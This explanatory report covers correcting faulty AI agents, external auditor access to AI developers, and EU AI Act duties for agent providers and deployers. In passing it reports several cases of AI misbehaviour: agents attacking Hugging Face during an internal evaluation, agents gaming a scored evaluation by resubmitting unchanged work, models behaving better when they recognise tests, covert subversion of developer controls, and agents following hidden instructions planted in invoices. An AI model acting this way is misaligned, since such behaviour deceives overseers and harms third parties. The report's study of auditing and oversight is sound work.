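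In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data that would correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best set of roughly 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap for all ten faults together. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, had closed 72%. The researchers rejected any attempt that made one of the faults significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to recognise tests. The result is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the same Petri score the researchers used for the comparison, and the full training also had to correct many things this score doesn't measure.

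Correcting the largest models takes longer, partly because the developer may first have to make the training safe. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

### Steering and the base rate

An operator with an open-weight model can add a steering direction without retraining. Whether this helps depends on how often the agent goes wrong in the first place. In the web-agent study, Aghzal and colleagues found a direction that turned about 85% of invented actions into valid ones and about 7% of valid actions into invented ones. If a share *p* of actions is faulty to begin with, the share afterwards is

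0.15p + 0.07(1 − p)

The first term counts the faulty actions steering fails to fix, and the second counts the valid actions it breaks. The table applies the formula to 1,000 actions.

| Faulty before steering | Fixed | Broken | Faulty after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 326 | 277 | 47 | 96 |
| 76 | 65 | 65 | 76 |
| 20 | 17 | 69 | 72 |

Steering corrects 85% of faulty actions but makes 7% of correct ones faulty. It therefore reduces total faults only if the agent's fault rate, p, is above about 7.6%, the point where 0.85p = 0.07(1 − p). The web agent invented 32.6% of its actions, so steering would remove most of its faults. An agent with a 2% fault rate would make more than three times as many mistakes with steering as without it.

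This calculation assumes that the 85% and 7% stay the same whatever the original fault rate. They may not, because an agent that rarely fails probably already handles the easy cases, and its remaining faults could be harder to fix. With the reformatted list of actions, where steering fixed only 58% of invented actions, the break-even point would rise to nearly 11%. The 7% also seems to come from only about 129 valid actions, of which steering broke 9, so the true rate could be from about 4% to 13%.

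Weaker steering would suit the more reliable agent better. At the lowest strength in the study, steering fixed 44% of invented actions and broke no valid ones. For an agent with 20 faults per 1,000 actions, this would remove about 9 faults. But if the true rate of broken valid actions were above 0.9%, steering would still break more actions than it fixed, and a test on 129 actions could easily miss a rate that low. An engineer would need to see about 330 valid actions in a row with none broken to rule this out with 95% confidence.

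Steering only the actions that need it would be better. For the web agent, the harness could reject any action that isn't on the list and ask the model again with steering switched on. At the rates in the study, 326 faults would fall to about 49 and 20 would fall to 3, and steering could not break any valid action. The wholesaler could handle emails that accept the wrong price the same way. This approach needs a reliable check, so it can't correct a fault that the operator has no other way to detect.

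### Editing what a model knows

Sometimes the fault is a wrong fact in the weights, such as an old rate of value-added tax (VAT). Training on documents with the new rate could correct it, but researchers have also developed methods that change one fact directly. One of them, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats a weight matrix *W* in a feed-forward network as a store of associations. When a vector *k* representing "the VAT rate in this country" enters, the output *Wk* leads the model towards the old rate. To get a new output *v*, a simplified version of the method replaces *W* with

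W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by *k* now gives exactly *v*, but the edit also affects other inputs. For an input *x*, the output changes by (v − Wk) multiplied by (kᵀx)/(kᵀk), which measures how much *x* overlaps with *k*. An overlap of 0.3 moves the output by 30% of the full change. The question about VAT on books might be such an input, and its answer should perhaps stay the same. ROME reduces this interference by accounting for the inputs the model commonly receives, but does not remove it.

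Finding where a model stores a fact does not seem to help an engineer choose which layers to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether edits work better in the layers identified by *causal tracing*, a form of the activation patching described earlier. It found that success was "essentially unrelated" to where causal tracing located the fact. The result held for other ways of locating facts, other editing methods, and several models and datasets. ROME and a related method, MEMIT, succeed by editing layers 4 to 9, even though tracing often locates the fact in different layers.

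A plausible reason is that every layer adds its output to the same running vector, so an edit in one layer can outweigh information from another. Tracing may still correctly identify where the information normally comes from, but an engineer should choose which layer to edit by trying the edit and measuring the result. In the web-agent study, steering corrected far more invented actions than changing the components that seemed most involved, which is consistent with this explanation.

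An edit that updates a fact in a model, such as a country's VAT rate, needs three kinds of test. The model should give the new rate when someone rephrases the question, use it to calculate an invoice, and give the same rates as before for other countries. Removing knowledge is harder to verify, because when a model stops answering a question, the answer may still be stored in it. A tester should ask indirectly and in other languages, and check whether a little more training brings the answer back.

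A simpler solution works for most agents. The wholesaler can put the current VAT rate in the prompt or have the agent look it up. This takes minutes, works with a closed model, and is easy to update when the rate changes again.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the wholesaler's agent used to accept a wrong price once in every 50 runs, and an engineer has changed the prompt. If the change did nothing, the chance of *n* runs without the fault is 0.98ⁿ. The engineer wants that chance to be no more than 5%:

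0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

After a correction, 149 clean runs, meaning runs without the fault, give 95% confidence that the fault rate has fallen below one in 50, but they don't show that the fault has gone. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 500, the engineer would need 1,497 clean runs. For rare faults, the number of clean runs needed is about 3 divided by the rate.

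The engineer has to choose the number of runs in advance. If the fault appears once during the 149 runs, the test has failed, and one more clean run doesn't change that. A plan that allows one failure needs 236 runs for the same confidence.

Trying several corrections also weakens the test. A useless change has about a 5% chance of passing 149 runs by luck. If the engineer tries ten useless changes, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Agents in Chen and colleagues' study tried to exploit this kind of luck. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of their 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". An engineer can guard against such luck by testing any correction that passes again on new runs.

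#### When conditions change

The calculation assumes that the test runs are independent and resemble the agent's real work. If the engineer runs the same invoice 149 times, the result applies mainly to that invoice. If the fault occurs only when an invoice contains a hidden instruction, a test on 149 ordinary invoices would reveal no faults even if the correction had done nothing, just as Anthropic's tests missed a bug that affected only idle sessions.

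Knowing the cause can make the test shorter and better. If one invoice in 25 contains a hidden instruction and the agent follows it half the time, the overall fault rate is one in 50. An engineer who tests only invoices with hidden instructions needs five clean runs, because the chance of getting them if the fault remained would be about 3% (0.5⁵). This depends on having found the right cause and on using test instructions that vary as much as real ones do. An attack written to get past the new prompt may still succeed where the old attack fails.

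Test results can also stop applying when the agent changes, for example through a new model, a different layout for the order data or an extra tool. The wholesaler should therefore keep the original invoice and every other case that has gone wrong, and rerun them after each change. Software engineers call this *regression testing*, and OpenAI uses it to check that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. It catches known faults that return but is little help in finding new ones.

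Large simulations can cover more of an agent's ordinary work. OpenAI used more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, in a simulation for GPT-6 Astra. If a fault never appeared in 54,000 independent runs, its rate under those conditions would very probably be below one in 18,000. But a model that recognises the simulation may behave better there than in real use, and more runs of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

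The wholesaler has an advantage because it can test the correction on real invoices while the harness holds every email for a clerk. At 1,000 invoices a month, it would complete the 149 runs in less than a week.

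## What access do operators and outside auditors get?

The wholesaler can test a correction on its own invoices, but it cannot find out whether the developer of a closed model trained it to agree with people. An outside auditor could ask the developer, who usually decides how much to reveal.

### What each level of access can settle

Auditors of the leading models have often only been able to send prompts and read the replies. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that a rigorous audit needs more access. An auditor with the weights can mount stronger attacks on the model, study its activations and train it further. Access to the developer's code, data and internal test results also lets the auditor examine how the model was made. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to disclose what access they had, because an audit that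 finds no problems is weaker evidence of safety if the auditor could only send prompts.

The table applies five levels of access to the wholesaler's agent.

| Access | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | How often the agent accepts a wrong price on the invoices tested | Whether an untested kind of invoice would cause the fault |
| Raw reasoning | What reason the model wrote down before the email | Whether that reason led to the email |
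| Training the model further | Whether a fault that seemed corrected returns after a little training | How often the unaltered model shows the fault |
| Weights and activations | Whether changing a particular activation changes the decision | Which part of training produced the tendency |
| Training records and staff | Whether training rewarded agreeable replies, and whether the developer knew of the fault | How often the fault occurs in the wholesaler's harness |

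Writers define these access levels differently. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), gray-box access includes black-box access, white-box access includes both, and "outside-the-box" access covers source code, training data, logs and the ability to train the model further. Casper and colleagues, however, count further training among the benefits of white-box access. Two auditors who both report white-box access may therefore have been able to do different things, so a contract should list what the auditor can see and do.

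*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of access, each combining access to the model with information about it. The highest level, white-box access with comprehensive information, might suit a model whose abilities have jumped suddenly or whose release depends on the evaluation.

More access doesn't always produce a better audit. In the *AuditBench* experiments, the tools that found the most hidden behaviours needed only queries. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum an audit needs because queries test the actual system, and they consider the results faithful to how it would behave in practice. For an agent, the results are faithful only if the auditor tests it in the operator's harness and the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises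 a test.

But no number of queries would have revealed whether OpenAI had trained the agents that attacked Hugging Face to cooperate with strangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that an evaluator who receives only the finished model, shortly before release, cannot catch a failure that occurs earlier in development. The attack on Hugging Face occurred at that earlier stage.

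### What an operator gets

The operator of a closed model is a customer, so apart from its legal rights, it gets only what the contract and the developer's documentation offer. Developers commonly offer *version pinning*, which lets the operator request one dated version of a model instead of using a general name that may later refer to a newer one. Without pinning, the wholesaler's 149 clean runs might have come from a model it no longer uses. But pinning keeps only the model constant. It would not have prevented the three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026, because none of them involved the weights.

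A pinned version lasts only until the developer retires it. If the developer gives 60 days' notice, the wholesaler could repeat its 149 test runs on the replacement within a week, but the 1,497 runs needed to test for a one-in-500 fault would take about 45 days. That would leave about two weeks to correct any faults found, which is too short to repeat the longer test. An engineer who wants to rerun an old incident on the pinned version also has to do it before the retirement date.

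After an incident, the wholesaler may need the developer to provide its stored copies of the wholesaler's requests, check the raw reasoning and answer a question about training. Before deployment, the wholesaler should find out whether the contract requires any of this and how quickly the developer must reply. A small customer may be unable to negotiate such terms, but it can compare several developers' standard terms.

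An operator with an open-weight model can keep using it after the developer retires it, because the operator's copy of the weights stays the same until someone changes it. If the developer has published a hash of the file, an auditor can confirm that the copy matches the original. Evaluators can also test the model without the developer's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past evaluations of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as "No company involvement", while those of GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 were partnerships.

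The weights don't come with a record of how the developer trained them. If an open-weight agent is too agreeable, an engineer can measure the tendency and train against it, but can't look up which rewards caused it unless the developer has published its training records. The wholesaler also needs someone who can do this measuring and training. It could hire a specialist firm and share the model, harness and logs, whereas a closed model's customer could share only the harness and logs.

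### Why developers withhold access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Weights are the riskiest to share, because a thief who copies them has the model and can train away its refusals. Competitors could also use a model's raw reasoning to train their own models. Sharing transcripts can violate privacy, since they may contain customers' documents.

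Trade secrets cause the hardest disputes, because the facts a company most wants to protect may be the ones an evaluator needs to judge a risk. This happened when METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The evaluators saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), they found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

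Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give others "a roadmap" for going faster and so increase the danger. That is a reasonable argument for hiding research methods, but outsiders can't tell whether it applies to each redaction.

Despite the redactions, METR disagreed with part of the company's assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

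Developers can protect secrets by having auditors work on the developer's premises and computers, so that the weights and documents never leave. They can also provide a secure interface. For example, an auditor could send labelled prompts and the code for a probe, and the developer's server would run the model and return the probe's accuracy without releasing the activations. The auditor would still need some assurance that the server had run the right model.

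A third approach is confidential review, in which a few people read the full findings and everyone else gets an edited version. METR wrote a private report for each developer that participated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The developers approved which non-public facts could go into the public report.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes two further ideas under discussion. One is to have company employees observe the evaluators at work, though staff might speak less freely in front of an observer. The other is to bar evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time, which would make it harder for one team to compare companies.

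### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An *embedded evaluator* works inside a developer but is employed by another organisation. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit such evaluators. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek approval over whole reports.

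Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI announced arrangements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on that announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and on the terms published in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

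| Evaluator | What it can examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, including those used for risk assessment | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, agent runs and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase of this assessment covers only that training run |
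| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff, over four months | OpenAI chooses the staff and may withhold some information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with raw reasoning, internal tests and many transcripts, over six weeks | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

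OpenAI's terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

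Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before OpenAI fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees OpenAI hasn't already approved.

The limits affect what the evaluators can conclude. For example, Apollo Research will assess the claim that models have not attempted subversion (covert action against their developer's controls) during internal use. Supporting this claim takes complete records, because a single attempt would disprove it. If Apollo saw only the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors had flagged, it would miss any attempts that the monitors had failed to detect.

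METR's ability to sample from the selected training run is valuable for this reason. If METR drew 300 agent runs at random and correctly found no misconduct in any of them, it could be 95% confident that the rate in that training run was below about 1%. This result would not apply to OpenAI's other training runs. METR had proposed a broader assessment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower.

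Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction, because an unreleased research model ran most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, but customers and the public won't.

None of these evaluators examines the wholesaler's agent. The wholesaler may learn from their reports that a model tends to exceed its instructions, but it still has to test how often that happens with its own tools and invoices.

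### Who pays, who edits and who sets the standards

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts access and free use of models. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either, and OpenAI covers the computing costs and equipment. By contrast, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group.

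That relationship appears to conflict with the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers. The signatories want evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess and to keep full editorial control. Anthropic's own conditions are that evaluators hold no equity in it and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a large firm and could plausibly meet Anthropic's conditions without meeting the forum's.

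Evaluators funded by donations can also have conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the forum's twelve members share staff and donors with the AI industry. For example, the head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations. He writes that its employment check misses pending job offers and that donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

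These ties create opportunities for bias but don't prove that any report was biased. People who have worked at AI companies may also know better what to look for. Bak-Coleman's strongest point is that even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be invited back. METR acknowledged a related pressure in its Hugging Face report.

Evaluators' publishing rights vary even within one company. Anthropic is developing three tiers for evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need approval to publish, which conflicts with the forum's demand for editorial control. Those in the second tier and the third, which includes METR, can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.

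Apollo Research cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If a researcher mentioned that training had rewarded agents for obeying strangers, for example, Apollo would have to find this in the records or wait for OpenAI to confirm it. The rule guards against mistakes and gossip, but it also lets OpenAI hold back true but damaging statements. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can still report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

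No common standard binds every company and evaluator. The forum published AEF-1 in December 2025, and Transluce, which founded and chairs the forum, will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. OpenAI has its own list of four areas and seven principles, which includes time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit, but it needs a deadline. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead proposes that evaluators start from the developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or disprove them.

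### From promises to obligations

At the end of September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". President Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary. It does not specify how the reviews should work, so a company could keep its pledge with a broad or narrow investigation. OpenAI counts its November pilots towards the pledge.

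State legislators have proposed firmer arrangements. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. In California, the 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and the 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register. Approving or registering auditors does not by itself determine how much a developer must show them. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026 and cited in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), includes independent evaluation in its full title.

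Government investigations and lawsuits can obtain records that a developer would not volunteer. A court can order a company to produce relevant documents, whereas Transluce can only request further access and publish OpenAI's answer. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the AI companies, and California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

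## What does the law require operators and developers to record and disclose?

Lawsuits and official inquiries begin after something has gone wrong, when the records may no longer exist. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some companies to prepare by keeping logs, describing a system's limits, and putting a trained person in charge of it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current law, shows that the Act also covers companies based elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU.

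### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model already cover them. The strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. An agent can be high-risk because it is a product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs outside safety checks under the laws listed in Annex I. It can also be high-risk because its intended use appears in Annex III, which includes recruitment, education, law enforcement and decisions about people's credit.

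The wholesaler's invoice agent is probably not high-risk, since Nannini and colleagues put such agents in that category only if they also assess creditworthiness. Its provider may still have to make sure the people it deals with know it is AI. Article 50 requires this for systems that deal directly with people, unless it is obvious that they are AI. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* notes an exception for tools that only assist a person who delivers the final reply, so the duty may depend on whether the agent or the clerk sends the email.

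Suppose the wholesaler also buys an agent that reads job applications, ranks the applicants and drafts rejection emails. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so this agent is high-risk. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a reason to exempt them, so the agent would still be high-risk if a recruiter approved every rejection.

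Article 6(3) exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which might include converting every CV to the same layout. But it never exempts systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate someone's personal characteristics, and ranking applicants very likely counts as profiling.

The vendor's descriptions of its product also matter. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general office agent counts as high-risk if its documents don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, especially when such uses are foreseeable. Terms of service that forbid using the agent for recruitment don't help a vendor whose advertisements show it ranking CVs. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that the draft covers agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A vendor presumably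 couldn't avoid the rules, then, by having one agent read the CVs and another rank them.

If the vendor has clearly excluded recruitment and the wholesaler uses the agent for it anyway, Article 25 can make the wholesaler the provider. The wholesaler would then have all of a provider's duties for a harness and a model it cannot inspect. The guidelines are not binding, and Legal 500 reported on 20 November 2026 that the Commission had not adopted the final version.

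### The postponed dates

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I.

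These dates are fixed, even if the standards are late again. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management. Companies that follow an official standard are presumed to comply. The standard on logging and human oversight is still a draft, so a vendor designing its logs today has to interpret the law for itself.

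If a system is already on the market when the duties start, they apply only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor could try to avoid the duties by launching its recruitment agent in November 2027, before they start. But the developer of the underlying model will eventually retire the version the agent uses, and moving the agent to a new model could well count as a significant change.

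### Which duty falls on whom

Suppose a developer supplies the model, a software vendor builds the recruitment agent and sells it under its own name, and the wholesaler uses it. The vendor is the agent's provider and the wholesaler is its deployer. The Act uses "operator" for every company in the chain, so the wholesaler's own duties are listed under "deployer".

| Article | Duty for the recruitment agent | Who owes it |
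|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the agent so that it can log events automatically | Vendor |
| 13 | Supply instructions that state its capabilities and limitations | Vendor |
| 14 | Design it so that people can understand, override and stop it | Vendor |
| 19 and 26 | Keep the logs for at least six months | Vendor and wholesaler, each for the logs it controls |
| 26 | Follow the instructions, appoint trained overseers, monitor the agent and inform applicants | Wholesaler |
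| 72 | Collect and analyse data on how the agent performs in use | Vendor |
| 73 | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Vendor |
| 86 | Explain a decision to an applicant who asks | Wholesaler |

Articles 72, 73 and 86 are outside the chapter that the EU postponed, but they apply only to high-risk systems. The rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in that chapter, so in practice the three articles should take effect when the chapter does.

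#### Logs

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces the logging rule. The log must record events that help to identify risks and substantial changes, and that help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. The article prescribes particular fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. For those, the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

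The vendor of a recruitment agent has to decide which log fields are relevant. Suppose an applicant says the agent rejected her because of a career break to care for a child. A log entry such as "applicant 418, rejected, 14:02" would not be enough to check her claim. An investigator would need the CV as the model received it, the ranking instructions, the tool results and the scores. Zhao likewise criticizes Article 12 for not specifying which records would settle a particular claim.

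*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions would not be enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion about who is responsible for what or from how people carry out oversight. This is a demanding reading of Article 12, and a regulator may not share it. But a record of what the recruiter saw before approving a rejection would help show whether the approval was a meaningful check.

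The six-month minimum applies only to logs that a company controls. If the vendor hosts the agent, the wholesaler may control none of the logs, and would need a contract that entitles it to get them before the vendor deletes them. Other laws, particularly data protection laws, can also change how long a company may keep applicants' details.

#### Instructions and oversight

Article 13 requires instructions that the deployer can understand and use. They must cover the agent's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, the oversight it needs and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also explain how to collect and interpret the logs. If the vendor has tested the agent only on CVs in English, for instance, the wholesaler needs to know that before using it on applications in Polish.

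Under Article 14, the people who oversee the agent must be able to interpret its output, disregard it and stop the system safely. They must also be aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the wholesaler to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Neither article requires a person to approve every action or sets a minimum review time. A recruiter could have the right training and a working stop button and still approve rejections without looking closely. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, so regulators should ask for evidence that reviewers catch errors, not just that a review step exists.

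#### Monitoring and incidents

Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse data throughout the agent's life, which is sensible because a single customer may have too few applicants to notice a fault. Suppose the share of applicants over 50 that the agent shortlists falls from 20% to 15%. An engineer would need about 900 such applicants before the change and 900 after to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The wholesaler may never have that many, but a vendor that combines data from all its customers could. The vendor would need the applicants' ages and the outcomes, which raises data protection questions.

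A *serious incident* is a fault that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by the recruitment agent could count as such a breach. The wholesaler would have to tell the vendor immediately, and the vendor would normally have to report the incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for the most widespread breaches or a serious disruption of infrastructure.

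A vendor can send an incomplete first report and finish it later, which removes the usual excuse for a long delay like OpenAI's in reporting the Medicare breach.

Article 73 also limits how a vendor can correct a fault. The vendor must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hinder a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer might first rewrite the prompt and clear the agent's memory, which could destroy the evidence. Stopping the agent and saving a copy of every component would protect applicants and preserve the evidence.

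#### Explaining a rejection

The European Commission's *AI Act* page uses hiring as an example to explain why the Act is necessary. It says that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes unfair treatment hard to assess.

Article 86 gives an applicant who receives a significant adverse decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the wholesaler. The explanations must cover the agent's role in the process and the main elements of the decision. The wholesaler does not have to describe the model's internal computation, which no one can currently do.

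Since the agent's own account may be wrong, the wholesaler would do better to state the criteria, the information the agent used and what the recruiter decided. It could also report whether rerunning the agent without the career break changed the ranking, though it would need the vendor's help if the agent is hosted.

### What model developers owe, and what regulators can enforce now

The duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires a developer to give companies that build on its model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. This information must include at least the model's intended tasks, its usage policy, the formats of its inputs and outputs, instructions for integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data.

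This list does not include the raw reasoning from a particular run or a record of which answers earned rewards in training. If the recruitment agent favours applicants who write confidently, the vendor cannot use the list to demand the training records that might explain why. The wholesaler is in an even weaker position because Article 53 benefits companies that build AI systems, not those that only use them. Most open-weight models with a free licence are exempt from this duty unless they pose a *systemic risk*, a category for the most capable models.

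Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. The Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can help put it in this category.

The amended Article 25 should eventually give the vendor stronger rights to information and technical access. According to Legal 500, it requires written agreements with suppliers of models, tools and components, and specifies the information, technical access and help that an original provider owes a company that takes over its role. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. But the article is in the postponed chapter, so the vendor should not rely on it before December 2027.

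Regulators can already enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models, its transparency rules in Article 50 and most of its prohibitions. The Commission has been able to fine model developers since 2 August 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the AI Office can also demand information, carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions about job applicants.

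Who supervises an agent depends partly on who made its model. With some exceptions, the AI Office is the sole supervisor when the same company develops the model and the agent. If the vendor builds its agent on another company's model, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. When nobody knows whether a fault came from the harness or the weights, the two bodies would have to investigate together.

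The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were undergoing an internal evaluation, and most ran on an unreleased model. A developer could argue that the exclusion covers such a test, although the agents acted on other companies' real systems.

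### Where the Act fits agents badly

The vendor writes its instructions and assesses the agent before selling it, but an agent can choose its tools during a run. Suppose the recruitment agent searches the web to confirm an applicant's last job and finds a social media profile that reveals her religion. If the vendor tested the agent only on CVs, neither its assessment nor its instructions would cover this source.

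Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* describes each new tool connection as "a new regulatory surface", because it can make more laws apply. Nannini and colleagues therefore want providers to start with a full inventory of an agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects, and to enforce its permissions outside the model. A fixed list of tools makes this possible. It would also make the agent less flexible, but that is a reasonable trade-off when the agent helps decide who gets a job.

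Responsibility is harder to trace when several companies are involved. The recruitment agent might pass its shortlist to another company's scheduling agent, which drops anyone who doesn't reply within an hour. The wholesaler would owe those applicants an explanation, even though a company it has never dealt with may have caused the decision. Each company would have logs of only its own part.

Hacker and Holweg argue in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that oversight should shift to the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents across different systems. A record kept there could show how the applicant disappeared from the process. The companies would still have to agree on who keeps it.

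An agent's behaviour can also change after the vendor has assessed it. The Act requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Suppose the recruitment agent saves notes on which applicants the recruiters liked and gradually starts to favour graduates of two universities. No engineer has changed the agent, and it is unclear when the accumulated notes would amount to a substantial modification. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

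The same test applies to corrections, so a new prompt that removes the preference for two universities might itself be an unplanned change that affects compliance. The vendor can reduce this problem by describing in the original assessment which parts it expects to change and how it will test them, because changes planned this way do not count as substantial modifications. Bristows also suggests a documented procedure for deciding when a detected change meets the Act's test. The vendor can normally assess a recruitment system itself, so a new assessment need not take months.

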